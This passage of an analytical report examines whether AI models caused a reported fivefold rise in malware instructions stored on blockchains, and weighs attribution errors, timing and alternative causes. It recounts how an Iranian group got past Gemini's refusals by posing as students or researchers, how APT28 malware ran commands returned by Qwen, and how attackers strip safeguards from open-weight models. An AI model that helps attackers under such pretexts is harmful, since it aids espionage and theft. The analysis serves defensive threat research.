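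| By the group linked to each contract | 3 | 26 |
| By treating Tsundere as MuddyWater's own malware | 29 | 0 |

The last row would be a mistake, but someone who knew Tsundere only from reports about MuddyWater could easily make it. The other two rows are useful for different purposes. Counting by developer suits an analyst who wants to know who supplies the technology, while someone studying Iranian espionage would want the entries that served Iranian operations, whoever paid the fee.

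How a supplier organises its service also affects the total. Moving ten customers to a new server takes one write if they share a contract and ten if each has a separate one.

Mistakes of this kind probably don't explain the state majority that Chainalysis reported. If states made about 7.4 of the 11.1 writes a day, their share would fall to half only if about 1.85 of those writes actually came from criminals. That would take about 30 contracts updated as often as Tsundere's. Iran's share is much more vulnerable to such mistakes, since nobody has published its size. If Iran accounted for one write a day, about 16 wrongly assigned contracts, updated at the same rate, would be enough to account for all of it.

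## Evidence on whether AI tools caused the rise

Chainalysis links the increase in malicious writes to AI, regardless of which groups made them. In its summary, the firm describes a link in timing, with dead drops rising 440% after Chinese developers released capable open-source models that, according to the firm, had "no restrictions" on writing malware. According to Chae, the reasoning is that capable AI tools reduced the expertise an attacker needs to build command-and-control infrastructure.

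According to Chae, the firm accepted that its measure can't establish AI as the only cause. Uko's wording, that the models "are linked to" an increase, is fair, but some of the news coverage was less careful. Claims Journal wrote in its headline for the Bloomberg story that AI "fuels" the surge, and Udinmwen wrote that unrestricted models had pushed the attacks up.

### The unnamed models

Chainalysis is referring to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and modify. News reports often call them open-source. Chainalysis does not name a specific model in its summary, and neither does Chae or Bloomberg, which dates the models' release to mid-2025. Chae says Chainalysis cannot identify a particular model with its method.

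Several releases fit that date, including two from Chinese companies in July 2025: Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, a programming model. But Chinese companies had already published capable models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder in late 2024 and DeepSeek's R1, probably the best known of these models, in January 2025.

UNC5342 began using EtherHiding in February 2025, just after R1 was released and five months before Kimi K2. Someone could therefore credit AI with the North Korean activity or rule it out, depending on which model they chose. Nobody can test the timing properly until Chainalysis names a model, or at least a month.

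The phrase "no restrictions" is also not quite accurate, because developers usually train open-weight models to refuse some harmful requests, although the refusals may be easy to get around. The Bloomberg story more accurately says that hackers can modify such models or remove their safeguards.

### Why nobody can ban the user of a private model

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. When someone uses ChatGPT or Gemini, the weights stay on the company's computers. The user needs an account, and the company can record the requests, refuse them, or close the account.

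Someone who downloads an AI model's weights can run it on a computer they control, and the developer doesn't see their requests and can't take the copy back. Vitaly Kamluk, founder of the security consultancy TitanHex, told Bloomberg that this gives malicious developers "greater control over the model and more privacy". Google acknowledged in November 2025 that it had no direct way to stop attackers from developing their own AI tools. It monitors the criminal market for such tools instead.

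Even when a company can ban hackers from its AI tools, the ban may not stop their campaign. The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* describes a Chinese group that used Gemini to compile information on people in Pakistan. Google disabled the group's assets, but the group still included similar targets in its campaign.

Running a large model privately is also expensive. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, so it needs a server with several costly chips. Many people therefore use the largest open-weight models through a hosting company, which can keep records and close accounts as OpenAI can.

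Google reported in November 2025 that APT28, a group associated with Russian military intelligence, had deployed malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The malware sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese open-weight model, through Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then ran the Windows commands the model returned to collect documents and system information. This is good evidence that a government's hackers were using a Chinese open-weight model by mid-2025, but the attack did not involve a blockchain, and the model was several months older than the ones Chainalysis seems to mean.

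If North Korean programmers ran a model on their own machines, neither Google nor any other AI company would have a record of it. The lack of such records is therefore a poor reason to reject Chainalysis's explanation. But the explanation still lacks direct support, which would have to come from another source, such as prompts saved on an exposed server or a seized computer.

By 2026, AI models were good enough to help attackers. Uren (2026) argued in Lawfare in June that open-weight models had caught up with the best commercial ones, so restricting access to the commercial models would no longer keep these abilities from attackers. This makes AI assistance more plausible for the later part of the rise than for its start in mid-2025.

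### What the timing can establish

Comparing two averages cannot show which of the changes between them caused the rise. For example, Google has not seen UNC5142, a leading criminal user of EtherHiding that spread malware through hacked websites, since late July 2025. Saying that dead drops rose fivefold after the group disappeared would be about as accurate as the sentence about Chinese models, but it would not explain the rise.

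The AI date adds little to the number itself, either, since the ordinary year-on-year rise was 420%.

AI did not create the technique. Chae, citing the news site BlockchainReporter, traces it to 2013, when the Necurs botnet stored its server domains on Namecoin, an early relative of Bitcoin. In 2019 the Glupteba botnet wrote data into Bitcoin transactions. Both came years before ChatGPT. By the time the Chinese models appeared in mid-2025, criminals had been using EtherHiding for almost two years, and UNC5342 had been using it for several months.

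The group's later route through Tron and Aptos was also in place before Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder were released in July 2025. Most of the activity in the wallets that Ransom-ISAC traced began in early June, so neither model could have helped design the route, though an earlier one could have.

Chainalysis told Bloomberg that hiding malware on a blockchain was not new, but that AI models were letting hackers attack on a larger scale and state involvement was making the attacks more sophisticated. AI tools could therefore have greatly increased the use of the technique even though they did not introduce it.

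Attackers probably don't need much AI to write to a blockchain more often. Updating a contract takes one cheap transaction, which a short script can send on a schedule. The lookup is also simple, and Netskope's guide illustrates each method with a one-line command. In September 2023, Smargaft's developer went from a first contract to a tested system in five days. AI would save an attacker much more time on the malware, the fake companies and the messages to victims than on the blockchain entries that Chainalysis counted.

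North Korea and Iran accounted for about two-thirds of new activity in the second quarter of 2026. If AI contributed to the rise mainly by reducing the expertise required, one would expect much of the growth to come from people who previously lacked it, but state groups already employed capable programmers.

If criminals made at least a third of the writes in mid-2025, their additional writes made up at most about a third of the increase. Even if all of those additional writes came from people who could not have made them without AI, two-thirds or more of the rise would need another explanation. AI could have made experienced state programmers more productive, but that is different from enabling people who lacked the skills.

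Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reports that attacks involving AI nearly doubled in a year. If AI had assisted every operation behind Chainalysis's starting figure, and those operations had then doubled, blockchain writes would have reached about 4.1 a day instead of 11.1. This is only a rough check, because CrowdStrike counted attacks rather than blockchain entries and covered an earlier period. But it suggests that something specific to blockchains, or to a few of their heaviest users, also contributed to the rise.

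### Other things that changed

At least five other developments could have raised the count. They began at different times and would leave different patterns in monthly counts, which Chainalysis could produce from its own data.

| Possible cause | When it could have begun | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| UNC5342's change of method | June 2025 | More entries on Tron and Aptos from a few related wallets |
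| Growth in rented malware | Mid-2025 | More contracts under each supplier's wallet |
| Publicity for the method | October 2025 | Many new, unrelated wallets |
| Better detection | October 2025 | Newly identified wallets, some with long histories |
| War with Iran | 28 February 2026 | A jump in Iranian writes from March |
| Capable open-weight models | January or July 2025, depending on the model | Many new operators, without a shared supplier |

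Of the possible causes of the rise, UNC5342's change of method has the best evidence. The new method took more transactions per update, which could not produce a fivefold rise by itself but would have raised the count in exactly the months when Chainalysis's comparison begins. The group's repeated Ethereum transfers in the summer of 2026 would have added far more, if Chainalysis counted them.

Rented malware is the most direct alternative to AI as an explanation because it has the same effect. Chae reports Chainalysis's own view that rental services let small attackers with little skill use infrastructure comparable to a state group's. Someone who can rent a working system doesn't need to ask a model to build one. Tsundere's administrators were also changing its server address more often between May and August 2025, around the time the Chinese models came out.

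A supplier can use AI to write the malware it rents out. Its customers would then benefit from AI without using it themselves, and a search of their accounts and computers would find no sign of AI use. This explanation requires evidence about a handful of suppliers, and researchers have not published any for those behind Tsundere or CastleRAT.

Publicity could have brought in new users from October 2025, when Google published its two EtherHiding reports. *Nation-state hackers deliver malware from “bulletproof” blockchains* brought the news to a wider audience. An attacker who had never considered the method could learn from such coverage that it was cheap and tamper-proof, and that a North Korean group relied on it. The eight unrelated malware families Netskope reported show that the method spread, though some of them were using it before the publicity.

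I think AI could most plausibly have contributed by making published techniques easier to copy. A competent coding model can turn a detailed technical report into a working program, so each published analysis might have produced more imitators in 2026 than it would have in 2023.

The same reports also gave investigators more wallets to trace. To separate imitation from better detection, researchers could sort the wallets by the date of their first malicious write. Imitators' wallets would have first writes after October 2025, while many wallets found through better detection would have earlier ones.

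The war with Iran started too late to explain much of the rise. If the average of 11.1 writes a day covers the year to June 2026, and the rate stayed at 2.06 until the war began on 28 February, the last four months would have had to average about 29 a day. Iranian groups would have had to make most of those writes, yet the only Iranian contract with a published history received three transactions in about half a year. The war may have increased Iran's own use without affecting the total much.

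Raghuprasad suggests a longer-running cause, in which defenders' success against ordinary servers pushed attackers towards blockchains. This explains why the technique appeals to attackers better than it explains a sudden rise in 2025, unless server takedowns also became more frequent around then.

### What the attackers asked commercial models to do

AI companies' records are better evidence that attackers used AI than timing is, because they can contain the attackers' requests. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that groups from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea misused Gemini during 2025. In its November 2025 report, Google described North Korean, Iranian and Chinese groups using AI at every stage of an operation, from researching targets and writing phishing messages to developing command-and-control systems and extracting data.

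Google found that MuddyWater, which it calls TEMP.Zagros, used Gemini to help develop custom malware, including a control server written in Python. When Gemini refused some requests, the operators claimed to be students working on a final university project or researchers writing a paper.

The operators also mistakenly revealed their server's domain and encryption key, which were in a script they pasted in when asking for help. The script received encrypted requests and carried out commands. Google used the information to disrupt the campaign.

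This is strong evidence that MuddyWater used AI to build command-and-control tools, work that Chainalysis thinks AI made easier. But the script contained a fixed domain, which dead drops are mainly used to avoid. The group also used a commercial model that was recording its requests rather than a private Chinese one.

The North Korean requests in the same report came from groups other than UNC5342. UNC1069 asked where wallet programs store their data, tried to write code for stealing cryptocurrency, and produced messages in Spanish. UNC4899, which overlaps with the FBI's TraderTraitor, used Gemini to write code and research software flaws. Both groups wanted to steal cryptocurrency, but Google did not describe either of them asking how to store malware instructions on a blockchain.

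In a shorter summary of the report, Google (2025) mentioned malware that generates malicious scripts and changes its own code while running to avoid detection. Such malware might need fewer updates from its operators because it can adapt on the infected machine, so it would not obviously lead to more blockchain writes.

Google's 2026 reports describe attackers' growing use of AI. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that AI had made attackers more productive at researching targets, social engineering and malware development in the last quarter of 2025. In one case, the North Korean group UNC2970 used Gemini to profile people at security and defence companies, looking up technical jobs and salaries. That would help in preparing a fake job offer, but UNC2970 is a separate group from UNC5342.

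Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes an Iranian example from the February report, in which APT42 used AI models to search for official email addresses. Researchers generally associate APT42 with the Revolutionary Guards, while MuddyWater belongs to the intelligence ministry. The example is evidence that an Iranian group used AI, but not that MuddyWater, whose malware read an Ethereum contract, did so.

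By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing "industrial-scale" use of generative models. Its report drew on evidence from Gemini, Google's wider research and investigations of break-ins, which might reveal signs of a private model that no AI provider could see.

Google Threat Intelligence Group published its September report, subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", nine days before Chainalysis's report. Kahan (2026) summarised its findings on Iran in *גוגל*, an article for the Israeli news site ynet, reporting that Iranian and Chinese hackers were using language models to develop attack infrastructure, create false identities and get past organisations' security systems. "Attack infrastructure" is the closest match to Chainalysis's claim, but the phrase is too broad to help much because it can mean an ordinary server, a phishing website or a smart contract.

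Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, covered a more dramatic case from September, in which an attacker used a group of AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out a series of actions, to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes the attacker as financially motivated, so the attacker was probably not one of the state operations behind most of the recent dead-drop activity.

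In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents. These agents could replace a blocked server and publish the new address without waiting for a person, which would plausibly increase the number of blockchain writes. If such use becomes common, the argument that AI is a cause will be much stronger for 2027 than it is for 2025.

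Anthropic's records have the same limitation as Google's. Its study of 832 banned accounts covers people who used Claude, which runs under Anthropic's control. The study can show what these people wanted from an AI model, but a sample of banned users can't show what share of attackers use AI or what the owners of private models do with them.

In its August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic described people linked to the Contagious Interview campaign trying to open Claude accounts. Anthropic believed they wanted to improve their malware, write phishing lures and produce npm packages, and it blocked them before they could send any prompts. The attempt is good evidence that the campaign wanted AI help in mid-2025. Being blocked also gave the group a clear reason to try a model that no company could stop it from using, but whether it did so is unknown.

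### Twelve of 405 malware samples

In an August 2026 analysis, Unit 42 examined malware instead of accounts and found that only 12 of 405 AI-linked samples had reached computers in real use. Kovacs concludes that AI speeds up malware development but does not improve the malware's success rate.

The low number is evidence that not every AI-written program is a threat. Malware collections can include experiments, researchers' demonstrations and programs that their creators never released. AI makes all of these easier to produce, so many samples may correspond to very few attacks.

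But 12 out of 405, or 3%, is hard to interpret without knowing how often ordinary malware samples reach real computers. If that rate is also 3%, AI made no difference to success. If it is 10%, the AI-linked samples did unusually badly, and if it is 1%, they did well. A fair comparison would need samples from similar sources and of similar age, since newer malware has had less time to spread.

The analysis is even less informative about volume, which is what Chainalysis measured. If AI allowed attackers to produce ten times as many programs and the success rate stayed at 3%, there would be 4,050 samples instead of 405, and about 120 would reach real computers instead of 12.

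Malicious writes could rise in the same way without the attacks improving. An operator can publish a server address before infecting anyone, and can keep updating it even if hardly anyone installs the malware. Unit 42's result is therefore compatible with AI having caused the whole fivefold rise. The finding about faster development slightly supports Chainalysis, though it concerns malware in general rather than dead drops specifically.

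The results of any such study also depend on how it detects the use of AI. Malware that sends requests to a model while it runs is fairly easy to identify, but code that a model wrote may look just like a programmer's, especially if the attacker removes the comments and disguises the rest, as the North Korean and Tsundere developers do. Private models make detection harder because investigators can't check their suspicions against a provider's logs.

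### AI in the campaigns themselves

The most direct evidence would be an operation in which attackers used AI to write the contract, the loader or the program that posts updates. Nothing published about these groups describes such an operation, but several campaigns show signs that attackers used AI for other tasks.

In April 2025 the security company Silent Push reported that Contagious Interview was using AI-generated pictures of employees for three invented companies: BlockNovas, Angeloper Agency and SoftGlide. Google later listed the same companies as fronts for UNC5342. The campaign was therefore using AI for its lures and EtherHiding for its malware at around the same time, although any given victim may not have encountered both.

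CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report describes a similar use of AI-generated identities by Famous Chollima, the company's name for what seems to be the same group or a close relative. In those cases, the North Koreans were applying for jobs rather than offering them. Neither use of AI has much to do with blockchain programming, and Chainalysis was clearly not referring to models like an image generator from early 2025.

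For MuddyWater, the AI evidence and the blockchain evidence come from different tools. Besides Google's account of the Python server, the security company Group-IB reported in February 2026 that a MuddyWater program called CHAR contained emojis in its debugging messages. Coding models often add emojis and few malware authors do, so this is a reasonable but inconclusive sign that AI helped write CHAR. However, CHAR received its commands through Telegram. ChainShell, the program that used Ethereum, apparently came from a Russian-speaking supplier, so evidence of how MuddyWater writes its own software is of little use in judging how ChainShell was written.

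The closest match is GlassWorm, an operation that used Solana to direct its malware. In March 2026 the security company Aikido found malicious code, hidden in invisible characters, in at least 151 GitHub projects and attributed it to GlassWorm's operators. The attackers had surrounded the hidden code with believable small changes, such as bug fixes and documentation edits, in each project's own style. Aikido thought they had probably used a language model, because making these changes by hand for so many projects would have taken too long.

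Aikido infers AI use from the amount of work involved and does not identify a model. This is still better evidence than the timing of a model's release, because it concerns a specific task in a specific campaign.

| Group | Known or suspected AI use | Blockchain hosting | Both in one operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC5342 and Contagious Interview | Pictures of fake employees; blocked attempts to use Claude | Several blockchains, from February 2025 | Same campaign, separate tasks |
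| MuddyWater | Gemini for malware and a control server | Ethereum contract, possibly a supplier's | Only separately |
| Suspected Iranian group behind the Bitcoin payments | None known | Payments to Satoshi's address | No |
| GlassWorm's operators | Probably edits that disguised malicious code | Solana | Yes, for separate tasks |
| Tsundere's developer | None known | Ethereum contract | No |
| APT28 | Qwen2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face | None known | No |

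Even in GlassWorm's case, AI would not necessarily have increased the number of writes. It may have helped the operators hide their code in more projects and infect more developers, but one new Solana entry can redirect all the infected machines, however many there are. AI would raise the count only if it led to more separate operations or more frequent changes of server.
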